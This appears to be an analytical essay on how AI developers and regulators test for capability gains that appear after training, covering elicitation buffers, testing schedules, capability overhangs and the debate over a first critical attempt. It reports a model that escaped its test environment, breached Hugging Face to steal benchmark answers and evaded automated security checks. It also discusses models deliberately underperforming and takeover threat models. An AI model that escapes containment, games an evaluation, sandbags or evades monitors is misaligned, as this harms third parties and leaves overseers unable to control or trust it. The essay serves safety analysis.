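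The published gains exaggerate the shortfall, however, because researchers usually measure them from a model with little elicitation. A good test already uses many of the same techniques, so the gain still to come is smaller:

remaining gain = total gain ÷ gain already captured by the test

If elicitation can improve a model by 20x in total, a test that captured a 15x gain leaves a further gain of about 1.3x, which fits within the buffer, while a test that captured only 5x leaves 4x, which exceeds it.

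The size of the buffer needed also depends on the technique, even within hacking. A buffer of 1.5x training compute might have been enough for OpenAI's focused training of gpt-oss, which added almost nothing to its hacking ability, but probably not for the larger token limits that raised the best agents' time horizon about sevenfold.

The schedule for new techniques is easier to defend. Anthropic has informally estimated that post-training improves by about 3x a year. At that rate, the gain is still within 1.5x after three months (3^(1/4) ≈ 1.3x) but exceeds it after six (3^(1/2) ≈ 1.7x). But progress may come in jumps, as it did with the first reasoning models.

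### The first year's tests

Anthropic reviewed its compliance after a year and lists the results on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one area, Anthropic had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It said it could not confidently predict a buffer with its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It had also finished its latest round of tests three days late, which it said gave its teams time to improve their elicitation.

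In the review, Anthropic called the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. An employee who had worked on the update later corrected this in an online discussion. The employee wrote that under-elicitation had been significant, but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across.

This defence is plausible for 2024's models, which were much weaker than today's. But it depends on knowing how far below the thresholds those models were, and Anthropic had just said that it could not predict this confidently. The defence also weakens as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and that ruling this out required more subjective judgements than the company would like.

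### From a fixed number to a realistic attacker

Version 2.0, from October 2024, dropped both the 1% rule and the sixfold buffer. According to the changelog to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic did this because it had found that specific methods could become outdated as research advanced, and that the science of testing was not mature enough to say exactly how large a buffer should be. Anthropic also extended the three-month interval to six months, because the short interval had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

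The 1% rule became outdated quickly. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model a month before version 2.0, and long RL runs soon used far more than 1% of the original training compute. An ability that needed this much RL would not have counted against an earlier checkpoint under the rule.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains the most developed version of the replacement rules. It required a full assessment when a model had gained 4x in effective compute, or when six months of new fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no better way to measure how much those methods added. The six-month limit was therefore the same however much the methods had improved, although the official in charge of the policy could order a test sooner.

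Anthropic now based elicitation on what a realistic attacker could do, instead of limiting it to a share of the training cost. Its testers had to assume that someone might steal the weights, and so test models without the safety training that could hide an ability. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and rarely refuse. They also had to consider what an attacker could gain from scaffolds, further fine-tuning and expert prompting.

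To keep a model under the lighter safeguards, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". It defined widely accessible techniques as those that a group with moderate resources could use without secret information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. Testers had to leave some margin for such techniques and informally forecast how much elicitation would improve before the next full assessment. Anthropic admitted that these effects were very hard to estimate.

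The standard therefore allowed for ordinary progress but not for unexpected gains. This is a serious omission, because gains from a new kind of post-training are among the hardest for a developer to forecast. The standard also left out techniques that only a well-funded group could use.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. On this basis, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the stricter ASL-3 protections, though it had not established that the model needed them. Under this rule, uncertainty about later gains is a reason to act earlier, even when nobody can calculate how large a buffer to leave for those gains.

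Under the same version, if a model needed ASL-3 security that Anthropic did not yet have, Anthropic would pause the training of any other model whose effective compute had reached the same level. Anthropic planned to measure effective compute during pretraining, so the rule could miss a model like GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 because of better post-training rather than a larger base model.

Critics objected to the loss of fixed numbers. A member of SaferAI argued that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds with vague descriptions and was asking the public to trust it. Others replied that the old thresholds had never been very precise, since version 1.0 described its list of autonomy tasks as placeholders. Another critic pointed out that a promise to check models "routinely" left unclear when the six-monthly tests had to begin.

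An employee who had helped with the forecasts expected Anthropic to repeat its tests early if it found a technique likely to change the result. The employee opposed tying a pause to the forecasts, because doing so could distort them. That is a risk when the forecasters work for the company that would have to pause. Outside forecasters would reduce this risk, but they would need to know about the company's unreleased methods.

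### Reports in place of a testing schedule

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which is built around published risk reports and a list of safety goals. Versions 3.1 to 3.4 have kept that structure. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, does not require tests at any particular increase in effective compute or after six months of new elicitation methods. It also no longer includes the standard based on realistic attackers or the requirement to forecast gains before the next round of testing.

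Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections for existing models and still sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report with its evidence about what its models can do and how well its safeguards work. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

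These rules apply to a checkpoint only if Anthropic releases it or starts using it internally. Anthropic tests several snapshots during training, but version 3.4 does not require it to. Each Risk Report does cover every publicly available model, so Anthropic has to reconsider its older models regularly. It could repeat tests with better scaffolds when it does so, though the policy doesn't require this.

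Anthropic also changed its promise to pause. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others went on, the least careful companies would set the pace. It now promises to delay development mainly when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances.

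A personal account of the change, *responsible scaling policy v3*, anticipates anger at the move away from "hard commitments" and replies that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Although this is true, fixed rules made failures easier to see. When the policy set a deadline, Anthropic could report that it had missed it by three days. Under version 3.4, neither Anthropic nor an outsider could identify a similar delay in testing a checkpoint.

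A better argument for dropping the old system is that tests can no longer always show how capable a model is. A buffer of any size is useless if the test can't show that the model is below the trigger level. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It had to rely partly on past trends and information from Anthropic to judge that the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks.

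### Acting on expected progress

One threshold in version 3.4, covering AI that speeds up AI research, depends explicitly on a forecast. Anthropic treats it as met if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, and if automated research could plausibly explain much of the increase. In its example, compute and methods each improve by 3x in a normal year, for a combined 9x. Doubling the rate would mean two years of progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81x.

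Anthropic declared this threshold met on November 10, 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based the decision on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card assessed a single model, while the declaration covered the company's overall progress.

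This shows that a company can act on a forecast before any test confirms it. But the forecast was about how fast new models would improve, not how much later work could add to a particular checkpoint. The forecast may also have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

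METR's review depended on extensive non-public data, which shows what outside review can add to a policy with few fixed rules. Timing is still a problem, because METR (2026) dates its observations on Mythos 5.2 to September 23 but published them on November 9, which gave Anthropic almost seven weeks to improve the model or its scaffold.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the law

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began with fixed testing intervals. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies dropped these numbers when they revised their frameworks in 2025.

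The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy set a fairly demanding standard for elicitation. Testers were to use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refused, and the best scaffolds available. They were also to consider fine-tuning if OpenAI planned to publish the weights. OpenAI treated any single result as a lower limit on what the model could do. It promised to reassess its tests as techniques improved but set no date for doing so.

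OpenAI went further than a fixed testing schedule would have required when it restricted internal work on Astra and paused RL training in August 2026. As in Anthropic's version 2.2, it acted because it could not rule out a dangerous ability. The Hugging Face incident also contributed, so the case doesn't show that the test alone would have led OpenAI to pause.

Google DeepMind replaced its testing intervals with an alert threshold, a score at which a model might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. The threshold creates a safety buffer with no fixed size. The company can lower the threshold or test more often if progress speeds up. It also tries to test models with the kinds of scaffold that people are likely to build. Outsiders can't easily check whether the buffer is large enough.

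GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most specific about later gains. It calls for lighter tests at trigger points that companies may define by time, training compute or stage of development. Full evaluations must use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what realistic attackers could do. Companies must also leave a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation and improvements after the assessment. The code does not specify the margin's size, so companies face the same problem that led Anthropic to drop its sixfold buffer.

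California's SB 53, also from 2025, regulates disclosure instead. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified model, and each developer explains how it decides what counts as substantial. The law sets no standard for elicitation and no schedule for tests during training. If an outsider builds a much better scaffold for an unchanged model, the developer does not have to publish a new report.

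| Policy | Standard for elicitation | Tests during training | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | best known methods, up to 1% of training cost | every 4x in effective compute | tests every three months |
| Anthropic 2.2 (2025) | what realistic attackers could do | after 4x in effective compute | full assessment after six months of new methods |
| Anthropic 3.4 (2026) | none stated | none required | Risk Report every three to six months |
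| OpenAI (April 2025) | most capable settings, few refusals, best available scaffolds | no fixed interval | reassessment as techniques improve |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | scaffolds that people are likely to build | regular tests, no fixed interval | more frequent tests if progress speeds up |
| EU code of practice (2025) | state of the art, matched to realistic attackers | lighter tests at chosen trigger points | new assessment after material changes |
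| California SB 53 (2025) | left to the developer | left to the developer | new report if substantially modified |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for stricter laws. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on the speed of development. He suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. Testers could use that time to try better elicitation while the company can still change its plans.

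Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards can catch up. Such a pause gives testers more time, but it does not by itself prevent risks from models the company uses internally.

### When elicitation can limit the risk

All these policies rely on testers to find most of what a model can do. Whether they can depends partly on who might use the model later. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that testers can set an upper limit on risk from human misuse if they are more capable than the attackers they represent. In its example, a team of 100 full-time contractors represents terrorists who act alone. The team probably has more people and more skill than all such terrorists together, so if it can't achieve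 something with the model, they probably couldn't either.

The argument works only while the model and the conditions of its use stay the same. No company can hire a team that outperforms everyone who will ever work on scaffolds and post-training. Redwood Research suggests forecasting improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance. When researchers publish a better scaffold, the testers can use it as soon as the attackers can. If the model has become dangerous, the company can restrict access, as long as the weights are still secure on its own servers.

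The size of the buffer depends on whether the company can still respond. If it controls the weights and tests every three months, the buffer has to cover three months of better elicitation plus the time needed to react. Once the company has published the weights, or someone has stolen them, repeating the tests can reveal a danger that the company can no longer remove. The buffer then has to cover every later gain, including those from methods nobody has invented yet.

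Redwood Research also considers models that deliberately underperform. Fine-tuning can remove this behaviour if the model underperforms in the training exercises as well as in the final test. But suppose testers use five of ten dangerous tasks for training and the other five for the test. A model that underperforms on only one of the test tasks would go undetected, because there would be no underperformance in training to correct. This problem remains even if the testers are more skilled than the attackers.

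A company can still use probabilities to plan for gains from ordinary technical progress. A reply in *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* accepts that no test can strictly guarantee against future elicitation, and proposes acting when the upper end of a forecast, such as its 95% limit, crosses the dangerous level. If forecasters expect a later gain of 2x but see a 5% chance of more than 8x, the company would act when the model came within 8x of the dangerous level. This rule depends on the forecast being accurate, and Anthropic's forecasts under version 2.2 were informal.

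Another proposal would base the limit on how well models perform on tasks where developers have already used a lot of RL. A comment on *we are likely in an ai overhang and this is bad* suggests that the gap between measured and possible performance has shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, because RL now brings out much of what models can easily do. Testers could assume that with better elicitation, a model would do as well on messy real-world tasks as it already does on similar tasks from RL. If it solves 80% of hacking exercises but only 40% of realistic attacks, they would plan for it to succeed at 80% of realistic attacks.

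Developers could calculate this figure now, and it is more cautious than using the 40%. But it assumes the same amount of inference compute as in RL, and an attacker could pay for more. It is also hard to apply to laboratory work, where developers have few exercises that software can grade and so no good score to use as the limit.

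## Does danger that appears after training come with more warning or less?

A capability gain that arrives after the last checkpoint test won't show up in those tests, but there may be other warnings. The developer may have months of experience with a model by the time someone builds a better scaffold for it. But installing a scaffold takes minutes, so there is no long training run during which somebody might notice a problem. How much this matters depends on whether people can recover from their mistakes and learn from them, and on who controls the weights.

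### The first critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that people cannot learn by trial and error how to control an AI system able to overpower them. On the book's website, *A Closer Look at Before and After* divides AI development into two periods. In the first, no AI system can kill everyone or resist correction, so people survive a failed safety method and can try another. In the second, a system could succeed if it tried, so the method has to work the first time. All safe testing happens in the first period. The website compares such testing to making a co-worker the mock dictator of a town to find out how he would run a country. The townspeople can still remove him, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

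The claim allows that earlier experience is useful. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives the example of the Mars Observer, a NASA probe that failed three days before it was due to enter orbit. Its engineers had learned from earlier probes and understood the physics very well, but no test on Earth had reproduced its eleven months in zero gravity. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve, built up over those months and exploded when the engine restarted.

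In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) accepts that there may be a critical try, one where failure would be fatal, but points out that this alone need not be alarming. Drinking from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, because the water could be poisoned, but the risk is tiny. People also landed on the moon on the first try, after practising in similar enough situations. With AI, the risk depends on whether weaker systems are similar enough to the first one that could take over.

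With advance warning, a developer still can't answer that question, but can know when to stop. Carlsmith notes that the first critical attempt may happen without anyone knowing it. If the dangerous ability appears during training, the attempt is at least part of a particular run, which the developer can pause. If a later enhancement gives an existing model the ability, the attempt begins when an engineer installs a scaffold or raises a token limit, which might not seem like a major decision to anyone.

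There could also be many critical attempts, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out. If they carry independent risks *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then:

P(no disaster in *n* attempts) = (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

Fifty upgrades to a dangerously capable system, each with a 1% risk of disaster, would give about a 40% chance of disaster overall. If the risk from the *n*th upgrade fell only in proportion to 1/*n* and the upgrades never stopped, disaster would eventually be certain. These risks are probably not independent, though. A system that had behaved well through 49 upgrades, with real power throughout, would give people some reason to trust the fiftieth.

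### Would smaller failures come first?

In *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, alignment researcher Barak (2025) expects people to get many chances to learn from a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with somewhat longer tasks. In hacking, for example, AI would match a top expert of 2025, then a top team, then a leading state. If models tended to pursue hidden goals, some would do it clumsily and people would catch them. Barak thinks it very unlikely that models would hide their intentions perfectly across generations of models while still making mistakes at everything else.

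In the book's story, an AI system becomes dangerous late in development, during a 16-hour run on 200,000 processors. Barak regards this run as a small addition to the earlier training, and doubts that a safety method that worked before it would fail completely afterwards. A critic answers that methods often look good under light optimisation and fail under heavier optimisation, as when a model learns to exploit flaws in its reward.

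A defender of the book replies that, however gradual the progress, people still have to apply lessons from failures they survived to a situation in which failure would kill them. A model too weak to take over also has a reason to behave well and wait. Others say that failures are already growing and that companies patch them one at a time without fixing the cause. Barak accepts that people might explain away the warnings.

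This is mostly a disagreement about how much carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay also argues. If later enhancements came as small, frequent improvements, people would have more chances to see a minor failure before a major one. But one model can be much more capable than the last. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes results from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GPT-5.4 solved 54 of them and GPT-5.5 solved 120, so a single step more than doubled the number of successful attacks.

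### Reasons to expect more warning

When an enhancement leaves the weights alone, testers already know a lot about the model and can concentrate on what changed. They can take a similar approach when the developer changes the weights moderately. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves without permission. In late 2025 it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found that the model was a low-risk incremental improvement, with no changes critical to those risks in its architecture, training incentives or available tools. The new model's time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend.

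The forecast held in this case, but METR's margin of error ran from 75 to 350 minutes, so the test could not have distinguished a small step from a fairly large one. METR could be confident because even the upper figure was far below the level that worried it. If the model had been closer to a danger threshold, the same margin would have left METR unable to tell whether the model had crossed it.

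A developer can also try a new scaffold on an older, weaker model before connecting it to the strongest one. This is a sensible way to find faults in the scaffold, but it is less useful for predicting how much the scaffold will improve the strongest model. Some scaffolds help weak models most and others help only the strongest, as Hu and colleagues found when models had to write whole programs. A small gain on the older model is therefore only weak evidence that the gain on the strongest will be small.

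Gains from scaffolds may be easier to supervise than gains from training. A scaffold often divides work into steps that people can read, and it can get more out of a weaker model. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model* argues that better scaffolded agents are good for safety. A commenter there expected developers to rely instead on RL over whole tasks in complicated environments, with much of the agent's reasoning inside the model. Much recent progress has come from long RL runs, which supports the commenter's prediction so far.

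Finally, a company that hosts a model on its own servers can test it again, limit what it does or withdraw it. This is the strongest of the hopeful arguments, but it depends on those controls still working. Yudkowsky gives the example of NASA's Viking 1 lander, which could receive new software from Earth until 1982, when an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the program that pointed its antenna. A company could lose control in a similar way if a model copied itself elsewhere or if staff could no longer see what it was doing.

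### Reasons to expect less

A developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public or stolen, and the many groups that could afford to fine-tune it have no duty to report the results. In its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI could use only the methods available in 2025.

Speed is another problem, because a company may need months to train a better model but can install an improved scaffold for every customer in a day. In Carlsmith's account of takeover, one AI agent might be able to overpower humanity alone, a group might do it by coordinating, or agents might do it without coordinating if enough of them sought power separately. People have time to notice and correct such separate attempts when they are spread over a long period, but may not if they all come within a short one. An upgrade that reaches every copy on the same day makes it more likely that the attempts will come close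 together, because all the copies become capable of the same thing at once.

AI systems can also shorten the time between improvements by helping to build their own scaffolds, as Claude did in its work on AES and GPT-5.4-mini did for questions about stories. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex, as saying that access to the unreleased Astra model made the team so much more productive that it brought some plans forward by six months. Codex is a scaffold, so the model was speeding up work that makes models like it more useful. People still directed that work, and a shorter schedule does not show how much ability the improvements added.

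A forecast based on how fast human engineers work may therefore allow too much time. If a company expects a better scaffold in mid-2027 and plans its next full test for that spring, a scaffold that arrives six months early will be in use before the test.

### Do today's models have unused ability?

How suddenly gains arrive also depends on how much untapped ability existing models have, which researchers call an overhang. If the overhang is large, one discovery could improve many models at once, including models that passed their tests long ago.

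People who believe in a large overhang point out that when OpenAI released GPT-3, nobody knew about most of the abilities users later found in it. Companies now put more effort into building the next model than into understanding the current one, so they probably leave many abilities undiscovered each time. An overhang would also complicate a pause in training, because researchers could keep finding new abilities in old models. Governments might then have to withdraw existing models as well as stop new ones.

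Sceptics ask for an example of a useful task that current models fail but could do with better elicitation. In their experience, models fail because they lack ability, for instance on difficult bugs in unfamiliar code. A very detailed prompt may solve the problem, but then the person who wrote it has done some of the thinking. One sceptic suggests asking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could, with maximum elicitation, match today's models. That would be a good experiment, and a developer that has kept its old models could run it. A lack of examples is weaker evidence, because if someone had asked the same question about GPT-3 in 2020, few people would have answered that it needed to reason step by step.

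The most practical objection is that companies earn a lot of money from coding agents, so if a better scaffold could greatly improve current models, products such as Claude Code and Codex should already show it. METR found no such advantage when it compared them with its own simple scaffolds, and it had reached the same tentative conclusion in earlier tests of several Anthropic and OpenAI models.

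This is good evidence against a large overhang in coding, at least from scaffolds, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of work. Companies have spent far less effort on agents that run a small shop or use graphical websites, and some of the mistakes these agents make look fixable. Gundlach and colleagues note that many of the benchmark-specific scaffolds they studied are fairly general in design. If they are right, improvements made for one kind of work might spread to others with little adaptation.

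Money may matter more than ingenuity in unlocking capability after training. In the same exchange, a sceptic estimated that vast spending on inference could bring out abilities 6 to 12 months before they would otherwise appear, at a price that makes this somewhat impractical. The sceptic meant this as a sign that little remains to be unlocked, but 6 to 12 months is a long time for a safety policy. It is at least as long as the longest interval between Anthropic's Risk Reports, and a state or a wealthy criminal group might pay a price that no ordinary customer would.

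Some researchers conclude that developers should use up an overhang early, while models are still fairly weak. Suppose that better scaffolds speed up progress by one day now but slow it by half a day later, because the easy improvements have already been made. If a day of preparation near the dangerous level is worth two days now, the half-day gained later makes up for the day lost. If the later delay is shorter than half a day, the policy does harm. Nobody has measured either number, so the argument supports avoiding large hidden gains more than it supports hurrying.

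### Hosted, open and internal models

The same enhancement can be easy to correct in one setting and impossible to correct in another.

| | Who can enhance the model? | Who would notice? | What could the developer undo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | the developer; customers, through prompts, tools, scaffolds and any fine-tuning service | the developer, its customers and outside testers | access, for all customers |
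| Open or stolen weights | anyone with the weights and enough skill and compute | the people who made the improvement, and others if they publish it or use it openly | almost nothing |
| Internal use | employees and the company's own AI agents | the company's staff and monitoring systems | access, as long as the company still controls its systems |

Hosting a model gives outsiders the best chance to notice a gain in capability, because thousands of customers try things that no tester thought of. Outside experts still depend on the company for anything the public can't see. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement and says OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

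Restrictions on a hosted model can also hinder people responding to an attack. iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face* reports that guardrails on commercial models led analysts of that attack to switch to a Chinese model. An attacker could switch too, so limiting one company's model reduces the danger only if no comparable model is available elsewhere.

The clearest recent example with open weights is harmless. Cursor further trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and this is publicly known because Cursor sells the result. A group that trained the same model to attack networks would have good reason to hide it, and the first sign might be an attack. Moonshot could then publish a warning, but it could not recall the copies already downloaded.

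A developer has the most control over a model while using it internally, but this is also when outsiders know the least about it. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a documented case. As Willison recounts, OpenAI was running an unreleased model on ExploitGym with its guardrails turned off. The model escaped its isolated test environment and then broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing which model was responsible, and five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own.

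OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) describes the model as a research prototype that the company never intended to release. After the breach, OpenAI deactivated the model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI could do this quickly because it held the weights, but it could not undo the intrusion. OpenAI was running the model to measure its hacking ability, so the case is not a clean example of a gain that earlier tests had missed. But it shows that a model can cause harm outside a company before anyone has decided to release it.

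OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes unauthorised communication and a message board that emerged before the breach and reappeared after a wipe. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier signals could have prevented the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding humans. More human attention might therefore have helped, at least with this model.

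The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web points out that the duty begins only when a company places a model on the market. The model mainly responsible for this breach was never placed on the market, so the duty did not cover it.

Internal use may become more important. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some people at the companies want to keep future models internal permanently. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

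Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and released models to widen. Releasing a model takes work on safeguards, products and legal questions, which a company racing to build the next model may prefer to skip. Even a constant delay would matter more as progress sped up. If time horizons grow fourfold each year, a model three months ahead has a time horizon about 1.4 times as long (4^(1/4)). If progress ran twice as fast, time horizons would grow sixteenfold each year, and the same three months would make them twice as long (16^(1/4)).

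Patel proposes extending Amodei's waiting period so that no company uses a model to build its successor until the public has used it for at least 90 days. Patel argues that a model too dangerous for customers is certainly too dangerous to develop the next generation of AI, because that work needs all the safeguards that public use does. This is only partly right, because a company has to stop customers from building weapons with its model but can choose its employees and watch them. Patel's argument is much stronger for monitoring, since monitoring that misses dangerous behaviour in public would probably miss it inside the company too.

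Public use for 90 days would let many more people look for hidden abilities before the model helped create a stronger one. Attackers would also have access during that time, with the company's safeguards as the main obstacle. Some abilities take longer than 90 days to find, as step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3 did, though far fewer people were looking then.
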